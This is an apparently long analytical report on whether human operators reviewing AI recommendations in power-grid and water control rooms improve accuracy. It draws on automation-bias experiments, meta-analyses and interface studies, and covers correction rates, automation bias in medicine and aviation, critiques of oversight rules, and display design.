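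The right comparison depends on the choice the company faces. If the law or a safety rule already requires a person to decide, the company is choosing whether to give that person an AI tool, and should compare the operator's decisions with and without the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this comparison, which they call augmentation, where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the software could act by itself and the company is choosing whether to require human approval, the company should compare the reviewed decisions with those of the AI alone. Vendors tend to have figures for operators with and without their product, which don't show whether approval improves the AI's decisions.

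*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity relative to a task, a protocol and a dataset. So a control room that achieves complementarity in ordinary summer weather could lose it in an ice storm, or after a software update that makes the AI more accurate.

### Shared blind spots and independent information

The more mistakes the operator and the AI have in common, the lower the correction rate tends to be. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express the overlap with this formula, in which *e*ₕ and *e*ₐ are the error rates of the human and the AI:

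P(both wrong) = *e*ₕ*e*ₐ + ρ√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₐ(1 − *e*ₐ)).

The correlation ρ is zero if the two sets of errors are unrelated and rises as more of them fall on the same cases.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the operator, working alone, in 10 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the operator would be right in 90 per cent of the cases that the AI gets wrong, so *c* could be as high as 0.9. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, the maximum drops to 0.64, and if ρ is 0.4, to just under 0.38. With *f* at 0.02, *c* must be at least 0.38 for review of this AI to help. At a correlation of 0.4, even an operator who never gave up a right answer because the AI disagreed would fall slightly short of that minimum.

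People can sometimes exceed this limit, because a disagreement makes them look again. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists reached the right diagnosis in 18 per cent of cases where both their first opinion and the AI's were wrong.

People and machines tend to have different blind spots. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had both classify noisy photographs and estimated the correlation between their confidence in each answer. It was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. These are correlations in confidence, not errors, so they cannot be used directly in the formula, and the machines were an older type of image classifier. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a second AI would be a good substitute for a human reviewer, at least if it resembles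 the first. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups containing both people and AI models were the most accurate because their different errors cancelled out.

Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine judgements that people and machines had made separately. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, consider complementarity well documented for such combinations. Complementarity is much less reliable when a person reads the AI's answer before deciding.

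One reason may be that people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent even though both rely partly on the same information. Suppose a database entry gives an operator 4 to 1 odds that a line is in service, and the AI reads the same entry and also reports 4 to 1. An operator who treats these as separate evidence multiplies them and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent confidence, when the evidence supports only 80 per cent. In the model, when the overlap is moderate, a person decides less well with a weak AI than with none. When the overlap is large, the best arrangement is always the person alone or the AI alone. The model also predicts that automation eventually becomes the best arrangement if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The joint-accuracy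 formula leads to the same conclusion, since any fixed *f* above zero eventually outweighs the shrinking number of errors.

Independent information raises the maximum possible correction rate, *c*. Suppose the overloaded-line tool produces 100 wrong switching plans, 60 of them because the database lists a line as in service when it is out for repair. The other 40 contain errors that a careful operator could see on the screen. If the screen draws on the same database, the operator cannot catch any of the 60. If the operator catches half of the rest, *c* is 0.2, and review lowers accuracy from the AI's 95 per cent to 94.1 per cent. Now suppose the operator phones the substation before approving each plan and learns about the repair in 50 of the 60 cases. The correction rate rises to 0.7 and accuracy to 96.6 per cent, although the operator is no more skilled or attentive than before. A company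 with a low correction rate should therefore check what information its reviewers can get before giving them more training.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the experimental evidence available in mid-2023. They searched three databases for experiments published since January 2020 and followed citations from the ones they included. Out of 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an operator does when reviewing a recommendation.

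The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

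| Comparison with the better of person or AI alone | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Decisions between set options, or numerical estimates | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |

Most control room decisions belong in the row for decisions. The results differ more by whether people or the AI were stronger, as one pair of experiments in the review illustrates. The same researchers used the same interface for both tasks, and the AI alone scored 73 per cent on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is probably part of the explanation,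 but even if people's judgement stayed the same, a stronger AI would make review less useful because it would leave them fewer errors to correct.

The combination did better in 44 per cent of comparisons among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, so an average of −0.23 does not mean that review usually fails badly. The test is also slightly unfair to the combination, because it is compared with the better of two measured scores, and luck partly determines which score is better. The losses were concentrated in studies from 2020 and 2021, and the averages were close to zero in 2022 and 2023, so it was reasonable to hope that people and researchers were learning how to make the combination work.

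Newer evidence on generative AI, such as language models, does not support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the results, with only small human audits. It included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are removed. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, not as a causal finding.

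Narrower studies are also mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, and rated the evidence as highly uncertain. Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in three of their seven studies, and in the other four the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with help from both a language model and a conventional planning algorithm scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives, which were people using the algorithm without the model and the model using the algorithm without people. Ordering stock is a decision task, so the loss on decisions does not occur in every case.

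The main criticism of the 2024 review concerns the experiments it included. Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave feedback on outcomes in any condition. The average *g* was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though this difference is tentative. The difference was clearer where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

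This criticism only partly supports human review in control rooms. Operators are trained and work with the same system for years, unlike most experimental participants. But they often never learn whether a plan they rejected would have worked, and if the AI is wrong once in 100 times, they see few errors to learn from. None of these experiments took place in a grid or water control room, so they cannot settle whether review works there. Still, they are reason enough for a company whose AI is more accurate than its operators to assume that requiring approval will reduce accuracy somewhat, until its own measurements show otherwise.

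### What average accuracy misses

Most days in a control room are ordinary, so they largely determine average accuracy. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 recommendations come on ordinary days, when the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, and 100 come on unusual days, when it is right 60 per cent of the time. On ordinary days, the operator corrects errors and spoils right plans at the same rates as before. On unusual days, the operator still corrects half of the errors but spoils 10 per cent of the right plans. Review then raises accuracy on unusual days from 60 to 74 per cent, but lowers overall accuracy from 98.6 to 97.3 per cent. A company that looked only at the overall figure would abolish review, even on the days when it helped. The company would do better to require approval only on unusual days, provided that it can recognise them in time.

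The benefit depends on the operator still catching errors in unfamiliar conditions. If *c* fell to 0.1 on unusual days, review would lower accuracy from 60 to 58 per cent. An experiment from 2021, cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives some reason to worry about this. People and AI together did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks when the cases were unlike the AI's training data. An operator who can phone a substation may do better. But the possibility of rare events justifies review only if the company has a reason to think that its operators will have better information than the AI when one occurs.

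Severe errors provide a stronger justification for human review, because preventing a few of them can outweigh many small mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, and suggest performance measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. This justification depends on the correction rate for severe errors. Suppose 10 of 100 wrong recommendations would cause a blackout. An operator who corrects 50 of the harmless ones and none of those 10 has the same *c*, 0.5, as an operator who corrects all 10 and 40 others, but only the second prevents any blackouts. Severe errors are not necessarily easier to see. In the overloaded-line example, the stale database entry does not change what the operator sees on the screen. Estimating *c* for errors this rare takes deliberate testing, because too few occur in normal operation. The company should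 also check whether an automatic limit could prevent the same disaster without spoiling any sound plans.

Accountability does not depend on how many errors the operator catches. People affected by a blackout may reasonably want a person to have had authority over the decision and to be able to explain it afterwards. There is little evidence on whether review provides this accountability. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

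Human review that lowers average accuracy can still be justified if reviewers catch enough of the most severe errors. Review can also be justified for rare events in which operators know something the AI does not. Accountability can justify keeping a person in charge of the system, but that person would not have to approve every action and could instead set the AI's limits and decide when it may run. If operators cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, requiring their signature makes them answerable for errors they could not have prevented.

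## Why reviewers approve wrong recommendations

An operator can correct a wrong recommendation only if they check it and the check can reveal the error. Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, such as opening the coupler when the plan is faulty. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it, such as overlooking a hot line because no alarm sounded.

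Requiring approval guards only against commission errors. If the overloaded-line tool fails to detect an overload, it makes no recommendation, and the operator has nothing to reject. A company that calculates the correction rate from its log of recommendations leaves out these cases. To include them, it has to count the absence of a recommendation as a recommendation to do nothing.

### How checking fades

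Reviewers often start approving recommendations without checking them because they reasonably infer that the tool is reliable. After 300 correct recommendations in a row, an operator can be 95 per cent confident that the tool is wrong less than about 1 per cent of the time. But that holds only for conditions like those of the 300 cases. A run of good advice in summer is weak evidence that the tool will be right during an ice storm, or on a day when the database is out of date.

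*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. So the correction rate, *c*, probably falls as an AI improves. The better AI can still be safer overall. If accuracy rises from 95 to 99 per cent while *c* drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the uncorrected errors in 10,000 recommendations fall from 250 to 80. But the operator now corrects only 20 errors instead of 250.

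Rare errors make checking feel pointless. An operator might receive 20 recommendations a shift from a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time, and spend four minutes checking each. That is 80 minutes of checking a shift, with one wrong recommendation every five shifts. If the operator catches half of the wrong recommendations, each catch takes more than 13 hours of checking. Preventing a blackout is worth 13 hours, but almost every check will confirm that the tool was right.

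Fatigue makes this worse. It may be why radiologists in a study cited by Mou and colleagues wrongly flagged more healthy patients as the morning went on. But lapses don't require a long shift. In the flight-simulator experiments below, sessions lasted little more than an hour, yet people with an automated aid missed far more than people without one.

Time pressure can make reviewers' errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7 per cent. The time limit did not raise this rate, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts gave the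 AI's number more weight. Earlier studies disagree about whether people in a hurry rely on automation more or less. In a control room, the effect would matter most for quantities, such as how much generation to redispatch.

Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Phoning a substation to check a recommendation takes extra effort too. If the operator has no source of information apart from the tool, even a diligent check can only confirm what the tool has already shown.

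Finally, operators may approve a wrong recommendation to avoid blame. An operator who rejects a sound plan is solely responsible for the resulting trouble, while one who approves a faulty plan can blame the tool. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as a wrong approval, a self-interested operator will override only when more than 75 per cent sure that the plan is wrong. A company for which an uncorrected error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override would want the operator to override once the chance of an error exceeds about 1 per cent. However, there is little direct evidence on how strongly blame affects operators.

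Making people formally accountable may not be enough to counter this. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who personally felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots simply feel more accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A company investigating an incident should therefore be wary of an operator's recollection of having checked the screen, even if it is honest.

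### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes classic experiments from the 1990s. In one, 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

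| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall score but made them much worse at handling its failures. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the 6 events that it did not announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it, and followed 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other students when the aid worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. If the events on which it failed had mattered more than 1.8 times as much as the others, they would have been better off without it.

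On average, these students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when 94 per cent were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested whether people ignore the gauges or see them but discount them. In one of three pencil-and-paper scenarios, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Skitka told them how reliable each source was. The students showed no general preference for the computer, which suggests that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges.

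The students preferred whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, especially when failing to do so could release radioactivity. Skitka calls this an action bias, although shutting down on a doubtful warning may be prudent when the alternative is a release. In a control room, this bias could lead reviewers to approve bad advice, because a tool that searches for switching plans always proposes an action.

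The simulator resembles a control room more than most later experiments do, because participants had to monitor several things at once and the evidence against the aid was on the same screen. But the participants were students with little at stake, and the aid failed on 12 per cent of events, far more often than a grid company would accept. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study found the same bias in two-person crews of pilots, so inexperience does not fully explain the bias.

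### Doctors who received wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine, so the rates below suggest what can go wrong in a control room but do not predict how often it will.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the suggestions were part of the experiment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The results include both the correction rate and the false override rate.

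| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong (*c*) | False override rate (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% |

Experience more than doubled the correction rate, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. The lesson for a control room is that ten correct answers may be enough to establish trust, and that seniority alone is not a sufficient safeguard. The AI was wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms, so the radiologists had many more chances to become suspicious than an operator would.

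Wrong recommendations can mislead reviewers even when they have been trained to evaluate them critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points.

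*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model. The trial had no group without AI. A physician who recognised and ignored every wrong recommendation might still score lower than one who received the right answer, so some of the gap between the groups could be due to the help that correct recommendations gave. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice lower performance, but it does not show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

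In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

When the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the physicians' own judgements of the sources, so the two groups may also have differed in difficulty. Still, the physicians who changed their answers had looked at the evidence and went wrong, which Skitka's explanation does not cover. A network diagram drawn from the same outdated database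 as the switching plan could mislead an operator in the same way.

Some experts resist wrong advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI's false findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers. They rated 19 of 30 scans with false findings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times, though the study had only nine readers.

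Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend partly on its participants and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Where studies with both experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Trained operators should therefore do better than students and online workers.

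### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations, which gets less attention than approving wrong ones but can do as much harm. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were initially wrong ignored the AI's right answer in 61 cases, while physicians who were initially right abandoned their answer after wrong AI advice in only 17. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, and that the physicians did better with it than without it but worse than if they had always accepted its answer. The correction rate was about 0.34 and the false override rate about 0.10.

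People learn from false alarms to dismiss warnings, often with good statistical reason. Imagine a pipeline that leaks on one day in 1,000, with a detector that catches 95 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. Over 10,000 days, it would produce about 100 false alarms and 9.5 real ones. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 91 per cent of the time and would ignore a real leak about every three years. A better detector or a quick independent check would change those odds, but telling operators to take every alarm seriously would not.

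One visible mistake can also make reviewers distrust an AI's output. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected an AI's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts. In 49 of those cases, they then ranked its final output second or third, which counted as rejection. Those rejections may often have been sensible, but with a comparison model, the same physicians distrusted 37 correct outputs and trusted 67 incorrect ones.

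*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites similar evidence from US courts. Judges in several jurisdictions often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raises the number of people detained.

The consequences can be much worse under stress. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this identification.

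The same radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected many of the right ones, so a company can't fix both over-reliance and under-reliance by adjusting how suspicious reviewers are in general. More suspicion would raise *c* and *f* together. To raise *c* alone, a company has to help reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Do warnings and training help?

Skitka ran a further simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of training.

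| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Explaining automation bias to students cut these errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Telling students they must check did not produce a statistically reliable improvement, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of the training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no instruction. A likely reason is that, without an instruction, people have no cue to check.

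Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error. Both students in each pair were responsible for monitoring, although the second also had multiplication problems to do. This result matters for infrastructure companies that rely on a second signature, particularly if the second person is busy with other work.

Other evidence on training is no more encouraging. The 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in the 2025 trial, though it is unclear whether it helped a little, because the trial had no untrained group. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of attempts to shape radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms, found no significant difference between the groups.

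Kahn and colleagues report more optimistic results from a target-identification task they gave to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answers. Their trust was better calibrated than that of comparable members of the public who had done the same task. Military education may be the reason, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove it, and cadets differ from the public in other ways.

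Information about the particular case looks more promising than general warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians without this information (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. But the students in Skitka's study already knew that their aid was unreliable and still followed it, so the traffic light probably accounts for most of the improvement. It would not help with the overloaded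 line if the models behind it read the same database as the system that made the recommendation.

### Can people do the job that oversight rules give them?

Ben Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that a person be free to depart from its advice, and others demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these rules ask, because they defer to wrong advice, their overrides tend to make decisions worse, and explanations do not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a more recent randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when they saw visual explanations.

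Green also concludes from this that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm it would never allow to act alone by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that person then takes the blame for the algorithm's errors. Green's main example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway, and if the score does change sentences, its errors matter.

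Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from bad design and that a better design can work. Green concedes one example: child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The lung pathologists adopted few of their AI's errors, and the traffic light improved physicians' scores. Infrastructure also has an advantage over sentencing, because many of the disputed facts are physical. For example, someone at the substation can check whether a line is in service or out for repair.

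The experiments support Green's case against rules that only require a person to be present or tell that person to check. They do not show that people cannot oversee AI at all. In the mammography study alone, correction rates ranged from 0.20 to 0.46, and experts do better on familiar tasks when they have their own evidence. But none of these experiments shows a reviewer reliably catching rare errors over months of routine work, which a control room needs.

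They also don't test whether oversight rules encourage organisations to adopt worse systems, because that is a question about managers and regulators. A company can check its own plans for this problem by asking whether it would let the tool act without approval. If it wouldn't, because the tool makes too many mistakes, then the safety of the arrangement depends on how often the operator corrects them.

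Green would require an agency to write a justification for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before adopting it. Defenders of better-designed oversight could accept most of this. But when the evidence is missing, Green would not use the algorithm, while a defender might use it and keep the reviewer as a precaution. Green's position is safer for a tool like the one in the overloaded-line example, because the company can keep using its existing redispatch procedure while it tests whether operators catch the tool's mistakes.

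## Designing what the operator sees and when

Whether human oversight can work depends largely on what the operator's screen shows and in what order. An operator who rejects a faulty plan has usually found a fact that conflicts with it. The screen affects whether they look for that fact, how long it takes to find, and whether the AI's answer has already shaped what they expect to find. Most improvements to the display also use some of the time available for the decision.

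### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) measured this with 312 online participants, who saw a number either before or after the material they had to judge. On average, their estimates moved 51 per cent of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68 per cent when it came afterwards. The numbers were not AI advice, but *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assumes in its model that AI answers anchor people in the same way. That paper also describes a less demanding arrangement, in which people work alone and consult the AI only when they are unsure, but someone who is confident and wrong then never sees the AI's answer.

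Making a judgement before seeing the AI's does not remove the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts, in their final estimates, gave a weight of 0.57 to their own earlier estimate and 0.41 to the AI's. Under a time limit, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. This is a weak test of judging first, because the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. An operator who had written down a judgement a minute earlier would probably hold to it more firmly.

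Delaying the advice has a similar purpose. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people received recommendations only on request or after a wait. Participants relied less on wrong advice, but their overall performance did not improve. That would happen if the delay raised both the correction rate and the false override rate.

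A full independent analysis takes minutes, but a short first judgement can add almost no delay. The overloaded-line tool takes up to a minute to search for a plan, and the operator could use that time to note which remedy they would try first and which nearby equipment they know to be out of service.

### One plan or several

An operator who receives a single plan has to look for reasons to reject it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. It filters out unlikely options and gives evidence for and against any option the person chooses to examine.

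Experiments have had conflicting results on whether it helps to show people evidence for each option instead of a recommendation. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw the evidence decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. They followed wrong advice less often, but rejected correct advice slightly more often. According to Kornowicz, the task was to sort houses into three price bands, and those who saw the evidence took no longer to decide.

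Kornowicz then ran a different test, paying online participants for accuracy. They used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate how likely that person was to earn more than the median income. Participants who could open evidence for and against each answer did not perform significantly better, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially. One possible reason is that Kornowicz put the evidence behind buttons, while the earlier experiment showed some of it by default. Neither experiment used experts.

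TenneT's GridOptions takes Miller's approach by offering operators a range of switching plans with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested how well operators could use it. The eight senior operators who use the tool each worked through 11 set tasks in the control room, one operator at a time. Four finished without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed. The average score for task success was 90 out of 100, and the score for trust was 69.

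Three of the eight then used the tool freely. They scored its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and its workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they did so well on the set tasks, so these ratings probably make the tool look better than it is.

Trained operators found GridOptions easy to use in the evaluation, but the test included no bad plans, so it can't show whether they would notice one. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching actions because they already knew them. This deserves a follow-up, because skipping the drawing saves time when a plan is sound, but an error may show up there.

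The best number of options also depends on the time available. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, held two sessions at TenneT in which senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. From these sessions, they designed three ways of working together:

| Timescale | What the operator and AI produce | What the operator does |
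|---|---|---|
| Real time | One plan to carry out at once | Limits the search, then chooses |
| Later the same day | A set of plans to carry out in stages | Weighs cost and risk, and asks for new versions |
| The next day | Groups of plans for different weather forecasts | Compares forecasts and waits before committing |

In the real-time pattern, operators can name the region for the AI to search and cap the search time, for example at five minutes, before the search begins. The same kind of control could let an operator exclude a line that a crew is repairing, a fact missing from the software's database. The study also proposes a screen with a timeline of expected congestion up to 48 hours ahead, but does not measure how operators perform with it.

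A list of options gives little protection if all of them depend on the same outdated database entry, so at least one alternative should work differently, as redispatch does. Comparing five options at 40 seconds each would also take more than three of the operator's 15 minutes, so two or three are probably enough for the overloaded line.

### What uncertainty to show

A confidence figure is useful only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident, but people may respond to the figure even when it isn't. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to judge eight factual claims with an AI's help. Participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers selected the claims so that verdicts shown with high certainty were wrong as often as those shown with low certainty. Participants still used 63 per cent of the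 high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the others.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI and found that displayed confidence only weakly predicted when they switched answers. So a company cannot assume that operators will respond to a confidence figure as intended, even if the figure is accurate.

A single percentage would be particularly unhelpful for the overloaded line, where the tool may report no uncertainty about a plan based on outdated data. The operator needs to know which facts the plan depends on, how recently someone confirmed them, and what would happen if one were false. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites supporting work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that people made better decisions about relying on an AI when they were shown where and why it might fail than when they were given general explanations of its reasoning.

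The software can find weak points in the grid by repeating the simulation with each nearby line removed in turn. This adds little work for the operator, who can read one warning in perhaps ten seconds. But a list of 20 warnings would take minutes to read and would probably be ignored, so the screen should show only those that would change the operator's decision.

### Explaining the answer or supplying evidence

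An explanation describes why the AI chose its answer, while evidence, such as a sensor reading or a repair log, lets the operator check whether the answer is right. Warren and colleagues separated the effects of explanations and evidence in an experiment where all participants could open the two documents the AI had used. One group also received an explanation of the AI's verdict, another received an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third received no explanation.

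| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

People who received explanations found them helpful and opened less of the evidence, but they were no better at avoiding wrong verdicts. The differences in the middle two rows are too small to distinguish from chance, so the explanations did no clear harm either. Warren and colleagues also found no effect on how much people trusted the AI.

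Other studies suggest that explanations can mislead people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people could switch from their own first answer to the AI's. Among those given written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with experience were better at telling the difference, switching 51 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. But when the explanation was a bar chart, experienced people switched more often to wrong answers (59 per cent) than to right ones (53 per cent).

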